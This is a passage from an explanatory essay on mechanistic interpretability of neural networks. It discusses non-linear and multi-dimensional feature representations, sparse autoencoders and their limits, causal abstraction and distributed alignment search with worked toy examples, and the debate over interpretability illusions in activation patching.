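where e_A and e_B are learned vectors for the two symbols and sⱼ is a learned scale for the position. This worked 83% of the time in the smallest networks and 87% in the next smallest. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, because the symbols lie in layers. Their search for subspaces did succeed in equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as input, so its failure here was probably not the method's fault.

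These networks are tiny, and the larger ones did have a subspace for each position, so the smaller ones may use onion codes because they lack room for separate subspaces. The length of an activation vector matters in transformers too. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changing a vector's length with changing its direction, moving the vector equally far in both cases. Changing the direction damaged next-word prediction more, while changing the length did more damage to subject-verb agreement. This does not show that transformers use onion codes.

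The best-established exceptions in large language models are features that need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. If Monday is at angle 0, each following day is about 51 degrees (360/7) further round, so adding two days is a turn of about 103 degrees. Neither coordinate identifies the day by itself. For example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for sums such as "two days after Monday", and moving the activation along the circle changes the answer predictably.

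In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters already on a line when text has a fixed line width. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than lying along a single direction, even though a linear probe predicts the count very well (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). The curve lies almost entirely in a six-dimensional subspace. To make the model treat a line of 42 characters as having c characters, the researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for c. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

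Circles and curves refute the strong version if "linear" means that every feature is a single direction. But each lies in a flat subspace, and a researcher can change the feature by swapping the contents of that subspace, which is a linear operation. If "linear" includes features that can be changed this way, circles and curves are consistent with the strong version. Swapping the contents of a subspace doesn't work for onion codes.

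As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained language model that had a non-linear representation in this more demanding sense. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) has since reported a candidate in two chat models. The variable governs refusal, and a linear map trained in the same way largely missed it. Kim's non-linear map worked well only in the middle layers, so it was apparently not flexible enough to succeed everywhere. Still, a flexible map can itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the network, and one study is not enough to rule this out.

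### Sparse autoencoders

If a network holds thousands of features in superposition, researchers need a way to find them without a list of what to look for. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of the one under study. From an activation x it computes a much longer list of numbers, f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

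ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix W_d is a direction, usually with its length fixed at 1, and the matching number in f is the strength of that direction in x. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the directions used, weighted by λ. The penalty keeps most of the numbers in f at zero for any one input. Researchers then read the texts that activate a direction and label it, for example "Golden Gate Bridge". They also call these directions features, so "feature" can mean either the direction or what it represents.

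In the two-neuron example, the penalty is lower for the correct directions. Rebuilding f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) from directions along the two neurons takes strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37, while using a direction along f₂ itself takes a strength of 1.

The penalty can also favour the wrong features. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. An autoencoder should find six features, but one with spare capacity may learn nine, one for each combination. Suppose "blue" and "circle" are directions of length 1 at right angles. The penalty for a blue circle is then 1 + 1 = 2 with separate features, but only √2, or about 1.41, with a single "blue circle" feature. The nine features give a good reconstruction at a lower penalty. But switching off "blue circle" removes a colour and a shape together, though the model represents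 them separately.

Several results from 2025 suggest that this worry is realistic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. On an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. The overlap depended on the autoencoder's design and was higher for those trained with a penalty like the one above.

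In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes. Some features of the larger autoencoders carried information that the smaller ones had missed, so the smaller ones were incomplete. Other features were combinations of features from the smaller autoencoders, so a larger autoencoder does not always find more basic features. For instance, a feature for "Einstein" could be broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

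In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They report that an automated procedure could label the resulting features about as well as features from trained models. As with probes, this can happen because a random network still passes on information about its input, and words fall into recognisable groups. A convincing label may therefore reflect the structure of the text rather than anything the network learned to compute.

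A feature can still be useful for controlling behaviour, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature was, even if its direction is not one of the network's basic parts. Some features are also quite stable across dictionaries of different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues found this for ten features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, each of which responds to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. Together, these features approximate the curve described above. Engels and colleagues likewise found their circles by grouping similar autoencoder features and looking at what each group reconstructed. It may therefore be more natural to intervene on a whole group, even if the autoencoder lists its members separately.

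Other methods look for such larger units directly. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the activations of a layer into subspaces without specifying in advance what each one should represent. In one layer, the subspaces included separate ones for repetition in the text, the previous token, position and the general topic. Two others had no clear interpretation.

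### Comparing the candidates

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, makes it possible to test different kinds of variable on the same task. In one task, a model answers questions about the continent, country and language of a city. Researchers swap part of its activation with the corresponding part from a run on another city, aiming to change one of the three attributes without disturbing the others. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report how often the model then gave the intended answer. These are the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

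| What the researchers swapped | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Selected coordinates | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Selected principal components (directions of greatest variation) | 62 | 48 | 53 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| A subspace learned for the task | 75 | 58 | 63 |

Swapping the whole vector often changes too much. More surprisingly, autoencoder features did slightly worse than the vector's own coordinates, even though autoencoders are used mainly to deal with superposition. The method for finding coordinates could select any number of them, and a large enough set can cover a feature spread over many coordinates. The learned subspace did best, but it was also the only variable whose directions the researchers fitted to the task.

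Two methods that added non-linear steps scored even higher, at 83% or 84% for continents, 70% for countries and 72% for languages. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may have learned the attribute themselves. So the score is good for comparing variables of similar flexibility, but not for deciding how much flexibility to allow.

### Does a network have units of its own?

Realists about vehicles think there is a fact about which internal patterns carry a network's contents, and that a good method would find them. On the pragmatic view, researchers choose variables for a purpose, and no choice is correct apart from that purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* takes the pragmatic side and argues that feature splitting in larger dictionaries is a problem only if one assumes a single true decomposition.

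The way Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts seems to support the pragmatic view. Gurnee and colleagues describe the counts as ten features, as a six-dimensional subspace, as a curve and as a set of 150 probes. They recommend the subspace for interventions and the curve for understanding how the model compares the count with the line width. But these descriptions fit together, as one would expect if they all described the same thing, which gives realism some support.

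Realists can also point to networks trained on data whose structure is known. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained a transformer on tokens generated jointly by five independent hidden processes. Nothing in the training indicated that there were five processes, yet the network developed a roughly two-dimensional subspace for each, nearly at right angles to the others. Here, one way of dividing the activations does look better than the rest, though natural language may not have such neat factors.

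In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, the philosopher Caitlin Mace argues against realism in neuroscience. Some philosophers allow that the content of a neural pattern depends on researchers' interests but insist that the pattern itself, called the vehicle, is real. To show this, they need to find the same pattern at other times, in other brains and with other instruments, or it might be a product of the method. But two patterns of neural activity are never exactly alike, and it is unclear which similarities matter. If a neuron fires a series of spikes, the vehicle might be each spike, the timing of the whole series or the average rate. Neuroscientists smooth and average their recordings until the patterns match. Mace accepts this as good science but denies that it supports realism, because averaging may discard something the brain uses or lump together patterns that the brain keeps apart.

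Mace objects to the suggestion that a pattern is real if manipulating it has effects, because interventions on brains are too imprecise to show exactly what had the effect. This objection does not apply to artificial networks, where researchers can set any direction to any value and hold the rest fixed. Mace's argument about finding the same pattern again does apply, because two networks trained separately have no common coordinates, and somebody has to decide how similar two directions' roles must be for them to count as the same. The different features found from different starting points are an example of failing to find the same pattern again.

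The problem can arise even within one network, because the same vector can play different roles in different contexts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that made a model answer questions as though they were factual when the prompt was otherwise empty. After a conversation about chakras, adding the same direction had the opposite effect. A realist could plausibly say that the vehicle is the direction together with its context, but this makes vehicles harder to find again.

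A more general argument for the pragmatic view is that causal methods cannot supply the variables they start from. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán (2016), in *Does Water Kill?*, points out that "Does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until we specify how people's weight would change, because exercise and illness both reduce weight but affect health differently. Similarly, "making a model more truthful" might mean fewer false statements, fewer misleading ones or more admissions of ignorance, and an intervention could achieve one without the others. People have to read the outputs and judge whether the right thing changed. Autoencoders don't avoid this, because somebody chooses the training texts, the penalty and the size of the dictionary. If this argument is right, the choice of variables is unavoidably subjective, and the best researchers can do is define them clearly enough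 for others to apply and dispute the definitions.

The advice is sensible, but the conclusion is too strong. People choose which question to ask and how coarse an answer they want, as the discussion of proportionality suggested, but they don't choose whether a variable works. The first researchers to study Othello-GPT looked for black and white discs, but experiments favoured "mine" and "yours". Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching without autoencoder features and made little progress. In hindsight, they had been training probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. If the choice were entirely subjective, it would be hard to explain why some reasonable choices fail.

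Geiger and colleagues suggest judging variables by how well they help to predict what a network does with new inputs. A variable that is native to how the network works should help with this. Suppose a model can determine whether a price in dollars lies between two others, and researchers have found the variables it uses. If those variables also take the right values when the prices are in Turkish lira, the model will probably answer correctly. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which variables found with linear maps did help to predict success on such variations. There would be no reason to expect this of a variable that merely fits the original examples. Prediction is a purpose too, so a pragmatist can accept the test, but how well a variable predicts depends on the network. The test can only rank variables that someone has tried, so a better one may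 always be missing.

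## How can a whole algorithm be tested against a network?

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing inside a network, such as a head or a direction, and measured the effect on the output. Such experiments aren't enough to show that a network follows a particular algorithm, because an algorithm has several variables that have to work together correctly. Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm is a correct simplified description of a network, and it provides a way to test this experimentally.

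The usual example is a puzzle called hierarchical equality. Someone sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiles. It is also yes for a diamond and a circle with a smile and a frown, because neither pair matches. The answer is no for two diamonds with a smile and a frown, because only the diamonds match.

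### One task, two causal models

A causal model, in Pearl's sense, is a system with one equation per variable. An algorithm for the puzzle can be written this way. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1 (A₃ might be 1 if the first face is smiling). B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂ and 0 otherwise. Likewise, B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄ and 0 otherwise. The answer, C, is 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂ and 0 ("no") otherwise.

A neural network is a causal model too, with neurons as variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard set the weights of a small network by hand so that it solves the same puzzle. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

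h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero, so D = h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference within the first pair. Likewise, E = h₃ + h₄ is the difference within the second pair. The second hidden layer and the output are

g₁ = ReLU(D − E), g₂ = ReLU(E − D), g₃ = D, g₄ = E,

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄).

An output of zero means "yes" and anything above zero means "no". The last two weights have to be negative. If both pairs differ, then D = E = 1 and the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, correctly giving "yes". Positive weights would give 1.98, which wrongly means "no".

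With inputs of 0 and 1, g₁ + g₂ alone would solve the puzzle. The other two terms become useful when the differences vary in size. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger version of the network that represents each object with two numbers, so D and E can be unequal even when both pairs differ. Subtracting 0.99 times each difference keeps the answer at "yes" unless one difference is more than 199 times the other.

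### Run, then translate

To compare the network with the algorithm, we need to translate the network's states into the algorithm's. The inputs stay as they are. B₁ is 1 if h₁ = h₂, which happens only when both are zero, and B₂ is 1 if h₃ = h₄. C is 1 if y ≤ 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. We call this translation τ.

We also need a translation of interventions, ω. Setting h₃ and h₄ to 0 and 1, for example, becomes setting B₂ to 0. The algorithm H is then an abstraction of the network L if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

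τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

To test an algorithm against a network, we can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into a state of the algorithm. We can also translate the intervention into one on the algorithm, then run the algorithm. For the algorithm to match the network, both procedures must end in the same state.

To test this, researchers use interchange interventions, which extend activation patching to the algorithm as well. Take a base input in which the shapes differ and the faces match (1, 0, 1, 1), and a source input in which the shapes match and the faces differ (0, 0, 0, 1). Then run the base input again, but with h₃ and h₄ copied from the source run:

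| Run | h₁ to h₄ | g₁ to g₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with h₃ and h₄ from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

In the algorithm, the base input gives B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, and the source input gives B₂ = 0. Copying B₂ from the source makes both variables 0, so the answer changes to "yes", as it does in the network. Both original answers were "no", so this is better evidence than a patch that only transfers the source's answer to the base.

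In this example, τ and ω follow from sorting the neurons into groups. Each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, no two groups overlap, and each group has a function that translates its values. An algorithm that passes under such a scheme is a *constructive abstraction* of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that the network's variables can always be converted into the algorithm's in three steps. The first drops some variables, here the second hidden layer. The second merges variables, such as h₃ and h₄. The third merges values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different", just as "scarlet" becomes "red" in Yablo's example of the pigeon.

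The groups need a translation only for values that some input produces. No pair of faces produces h₃ = 5 and h₄ = 2, so that setting has no counterpart in the algorithm, and the test does not show what the network would do with it.

### Scoring a partial match

Constructive abstraction either holds or fails, and for a trained network it usually fails somewhere. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) remarks that this makes it hard to reason about partial explanations. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

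IIA = interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output / all interventions tried.

The handmade network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 pairs of base and source. If we align B₁ with h₁ and h₂ together, all 256 swaps match and the IIA is 100%. If we wrongly align B₁ with h₁ alone, 176 of the 256 swaps still match, an IIA of 69%. A swap fails, for example, when the shapes match in the base and the source has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Here h₁ is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing, although B₁ should change from 1 to 0. Even swapping a neuron that does nothing would score 50%, because the base and the source have the same value of B₁ half the time. An IIA of 69% therefore does not mean that 69% of the algorithm is present, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless alignment would score.

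IIA is also an average, so it can be high even if the algorithm fails completely on a rare kind of input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues mention a measure that takes the largest error instead.

### When the variables are not groups of neurons

Training is unlikely to produce such tidy groups. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂". Its two hidden neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

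h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, and it is correct for all four inputs. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and suppose that h₁ holds the first input. Copying h₁ from the source should then have the same effect as changing the base to (1, 1), making the output "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, so their sum is 1.54, below the 1.8 threshold.

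The alignment fails because each neuron mixes both inputs. If we rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly x₁. Copying that coordinate and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer is "true".

Geiger, Harding and Icard call a reversible change of variables like this a translation. It loses no information, unlike grouping neurons and merging their values. An algorithm is an *abstraction under translation* of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation.

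Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a suitable rotation automatically. It works like this:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions, k, for each variable.
2. The computer runs the network on a base and a source input and saves the hidden vectors, h_base and h_source.
3. It rotates both vectors with a matrix R, replaces k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source, and rotates back. If P keeps those k coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new vector is h′ = h_base + RᵀPR(h_source − h_base).
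4. The network finishes its run from h′. Meanwhile, the algorithm makes the corresponding swap and computes its own answer.
5. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's answer closer to the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

After many pairs of inputs, the researcher measures the IIA, ideally on pairs that played no part in training R.

### Two perfect scores

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on hierarchical equality, using a random vector for each object. The networks solved the task perfectly on vectors they had never seen. The researchers first searched for groups of neurons that could correspond to B₁ and B₂, and the best IIA was 0.60. With DAS, IIA in a layer of 16 neurons was 0.97 with two dimensions per variable and 1.00 with eight. Replacing the learned rotation with the nearest arrangement of single neurons lowered IIA to 0.73.

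They also tried two other algorithms that never make a mistake on the puzzle. One computes only whether the first pair matches and leaves everything else to the last step. It reached 0.99, as expected, because it is the original algorithm without B₂. The other stores the identity of the first object and leaves all comparisons to the last step. It stayed at about 0.5, so the interventions ruled it out, which the networks' answers alone could not have done.

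These scores are from the swaps used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. To see how much DAS could raise the IIA by itself, the researchers applied it to networks with random weights. It could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16 input numbers, because a very wide layer contains many accidental structures. The layers in the main experiment had only 16 or 32 neurons, so accidental structures are unlikely to explain the scores there.

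The second experiment shows that even a perfect score can mislead. BERT was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences are negated and one for whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car". The algorithm reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9.

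The researchers then used a second rotation to look for smaller parts inside the entailment subspace, and found one that behaved like the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace apparently held both words, and later layers computed the relation between them. Swapping two words between sentences also swaps their relation, so the first test could not distinguish a subspace that holds the words from one that holds the relation. In the puzzle networks, the same check did not find the first object inside the subspace for "the first pair matches" (IIA was 0.51, which is chance).

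### Prices in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, took the method to what was then a large model. Alpaca had 7 billion weights and could follow instructions. They asked it to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers used a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, and compared four algorithms:

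| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The mid-point between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits, as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The gap between the first two algorithms and the last two is wider than it looks from the raw scores, because the last two have a higher baseline. An IIA of 0.90 can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap occasionally puts the model in a better state than its own computation did.

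Reusing a trained rotation in new conditions gives more persuasive evidence, because a rotation that only pushed the output towards "Yes" should fail these tests. A rotation trained with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars had an IIA of 0.95 with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. A rotation for the two-variable algorithm still reached 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". In a model with random weights, DAS reached as high as 0.69, about the score from always giving the most common answer, but this fell to zero in every test under new conditions.

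The case against the other two algorithms is weaker because the researchers searched only the positions from the price onwards. The mid-point and the interval depend only on the limits, which come before the price in the prompt, so Alpaca could have stored either one earlier and retrieved it through attention.

### Finding out where an algorithm fails

DAS is still in regular use. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains a separate alignment for every layer and sentence position to study syntax in several languages. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, although the circles that represent weekdays and months would have suggested that it rotates around the circle instead. Researchers have to specify which layer DAS searches, and *PLOT* (2026)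 tries to narrow down the choice by matching the effects of intervening on the algorithm's variables with the effects of intervening at many places in the network.

Middling scores are the hardest to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) suggest checking which inputs a score comes from. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each of the three is true half the time. At one place in layer 7, an alignment with the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. They then looked for sets of inputs that could be swapped with one another without errors. The alignment worked among inputs where "o₁ and o₂" was false, in which case the answer is o₃.

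A place that carried only o₃ would produce about this score. A swap there goes wrong only if o₃ is false in the source and "o₁ and o₂" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. This has probability 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, so the expected IIA is 0.81. The place therefore probably holds a clean copy of part of the answer rather than a noisy copy of all of it. When Li, Tan and colleagues added "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm as a separate variable, DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for it elsewhere.

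### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Philosophers have long disagreed about when a physical system carries out a computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also stand in the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make this requirement precise. Their principle of "no computation without abstraction" holds that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction under translation of the system.

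The principle states a necessary condition and leaves open whether it is sufficient, for two reasons. Some philosophers think computing also requires states with the right content, which a match in causal structure may not guarantee. The principle also allows any reversible translation, however strange.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of a strange change of variables. Their circuit has two inner variables. D₁ records whether the first pair of inputs matches, but no later step uses it. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D₂. They then define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂. This change of variables is reversible and turns the circuit into the original algorithm, in which B₁ and B₂ jointly determine the answer.

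Suppose the shapes match and the faces differ, so that B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and the answer is "no". Setting B₁ to 0 should change the answer to "yes". In the circuit, setting D₁ to 0 does nothing, so to get the right effect, one also has to replace the function for D₂ with one that depends only on the faces. The circuit therefore meets the condition, but the intervention supplies much of the computation. Many people would deny that the circuit compares each pair and then compares the results.

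If any translation is allowed, nearly any network that solves a task would satisfy the condition for every algorithm that solves it. Rotations are much more restrictive, which is one reason to prefer them. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to treat the condition as sufficient when the aim is only to control one well-defined behaviour, but they want more when the aim is to predict new behaviour. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we would expect her to solve it with shapes and arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. The strange circuit gives us no reason to expect this, because no part of it uses a separate judgement about the second pair.

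### From the algorithm's variable to the network's state

Causal abstraction may also explain how an internal state gets its content. If the inputs already stand for shapes and faces and the output for "yes" or "no", then on a functional-role account B₂ in the algorithm means "the two faces match", and it meets Harding's three criteria. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that the network's state inherits this content from the variable it is aligned with. In the handmade network, h₃ and h₄ together would represent whether the faces match.

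The content a state inherits from a variable may be coarser than what the state carries. The pair (h₃, h₄) is (1, 0) if only the first face is smiling and (0, 1) if only the second is, so it records which face is smiling. But the next layer uses only the sum of h₃ and h₄, so swapping (1, 0) and (0, 1) never changes the answer, and "the faces differ" is a fair description of what the network uses. In BERT, the finer distinctions affected the output. The state aligned with "the first word entails the second" contained the words themselves, and changing one word's part of it had the effect that changing the word should have. The content inherited from the first algorithm would have been wrong, or at least incomplete, despite the perfect IIA. Researchers therefore need to test finer algorithms as well before crediting a state with a variable's content.

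The vehicle that carries the content also becomes more abstract as the translations get more complicated. In the handmade network it is a pair of neurons. After a rotation it is a region of activation space that no single neuron defines. In the strange circuit, no setting of D₁ has the right effects, so Geiger, Harding and Icard have to identify the vehicle of "the shapes match" with an operation that rewrites part of the circuit. They accept this consequence and note that the operation even satisfies the three criteria. One could equally take it as a reason to reject the translation, since a representation is supposed to be something the system itself uses, and the circuit performs that operation only when somebody intervenes.

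## When do interventions give the wrong answer?

Interventions on a network can mislead in two ways. They can give a false positive, where a patch changes the answer through a route that plays no part when the network runs normally. They can also give a false negative, where researchers remove a component that produced the answer but see almost no change because other components make up for the loss.

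### A patch through a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the false positive with a tiny network. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units and adds them up with fixed weights:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The network copies its input x to its output through h₃. Unit h₁ also contains x, but its output weight is 0, so it is *disconnected* from the output. Unit h₂ has the largest output weight but is 0 for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it *dormant*.

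Suppose a researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = −1. This replaces the part of the activation that lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone. That part is 0.5 × (1, 1, 0) in the first run and −0.5 × (1, 1, 0) in the second, so the patch adds (1, 1, 0):

(−1, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1), output = 2·1 − 1 = 1.

The output changes from −1 to 1, just as if the patch had carried over x, and the same happens for any two inputs. But h₃ keeps its old value. The patch takes the difference between the runs from h₁, which cannot affect the output, and passes it to h₂, which normally never varies. Patching either of these units alone leaves the output unchanged. So does patching both together, because this sets them to (1, 0), and the 1 has no effect on the output.

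The MLP layers of a transformer meet the conditions for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons, and its second matrix turns their activity into 768 numbers that are added to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activity therefore have no effect on the rest of the model. They can still carry plenty of information about the text, because the layer reads the whole residual stream. The matrix can also write in almost any direction, so some pattern of hidden activity would produce whatever signal the later layers respond to, even if that pattern never occurs during the task. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components.

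### Names and facts in GPT-2

They looked for such a direction in the circuit for indirect object identification. In this circuit, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass information to the later name mover heads about whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier patching experiments had found no significant contribution from it.

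Makelov and colleagues used DAS, the method that learns a subspace by gradient descent, to find one direction in this MLP's hidden activity and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured

decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before it).

A decrease of 0% means no effect, and one above 100% means that the network now scores the wrong name higher on average. The test sentences had different names, places and wording from the training sentences. For each direction, the researchers also patched only its useful part, which in the MLP is the part that can affect the layer's output and in the residual stream is the part that the name movers can read.

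| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its useful part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the direction in the MLP removes almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a part of it that cannot affect the output by itself, as in the toy network. The direction in the residual stream has neither problem.

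The researchers then replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so this is good evidence that the effect depends on where the layer is rather than on what it has learned.

They found a more extreme version in factual recall. GPT-2 XL completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a direction in an MLP layer to make the model complete the first prompt with the second answer. Patching along these directions changed the answer, but patching along only their useful parts did not, and patching the whole MLP layer had a negligible effect.

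This may explain why the editing method ROME also works in layers where causal tracing does not find the fact. Makelov and colleagues prove that every patch along one direction of an MLP has a ROME-style edit with the same effect on the layer's output at that token. They could also approximate actual ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by changing the activation along one direction. When they kept only the useful part of that direction, the edits' success score fell below 0.001, where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. An edit can therefore work through a dormant route in a layer that never stored the fact.

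### Illusion or discovery?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers behind DAS object that the test also rejects h₃, the unit that obviously carries x in the toy network. Only the part of h₃'s direction (0, 0, 1) that lies along the output weights (0, 2, 1) is useful. Patching with this part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has only 20% of the original effect.

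That figure depends on leaving the useful part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, restores the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expect it to increase the loss. The test still fails, because the useful part of (1, 1, 0) lies on the same line, so the misleading direction also passes after rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and so does better than h₃. The test cannot work in a network with a single output, where only one direction is useful. It makes more sense in GPT-2's MLP, where 768 dimensions are useful and a direction's useful part can really be dormant.

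Another objection is that patching the MLP direction changed which name GPT-2 preferred in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. Wu and colleagues would read 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that a 50% decrease in logit difference can be trivial, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true in general, but GPT-2's average logit difference here is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and reducing it by 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1. The effect is too weak to change many answers but far from trivial, especially as several components normally contribute to the answer.

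Wu and colleagues have a better case against the experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it only had to match the algorithm "return the other prompt's answer". Many directions can probably do that. In the published version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems to be strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, one of the inventors of DAS, is an author of both this version and Wu and colleagues' reply.

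The remaining dispute is over whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues think that a patch along (1, 1, 0) reveals a fact about how the network represents x. They have a point, because one can describe the toy network equally well with these three directions:

- (1, 1, 0) varies with x and affects the output.
- (1, −1, 2) varies with x but has no effect on the output.
- (1, −1, −1) is silent for every input but would affect the output.

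In this description, the supposedly misleading direction carries x, while one of the other two is disconnected and the other is dormant. Nothing inside the toy network gives a reason to prefer the original units. Makelov and colleagues accept this and base their argument on the boundaries between a transformer's components. Making the MLP direction look like the real carrier of the names' positions would require mixing the MLP's neurons with the outputs of attention heads, and the two kinds of component seem to have different functions.

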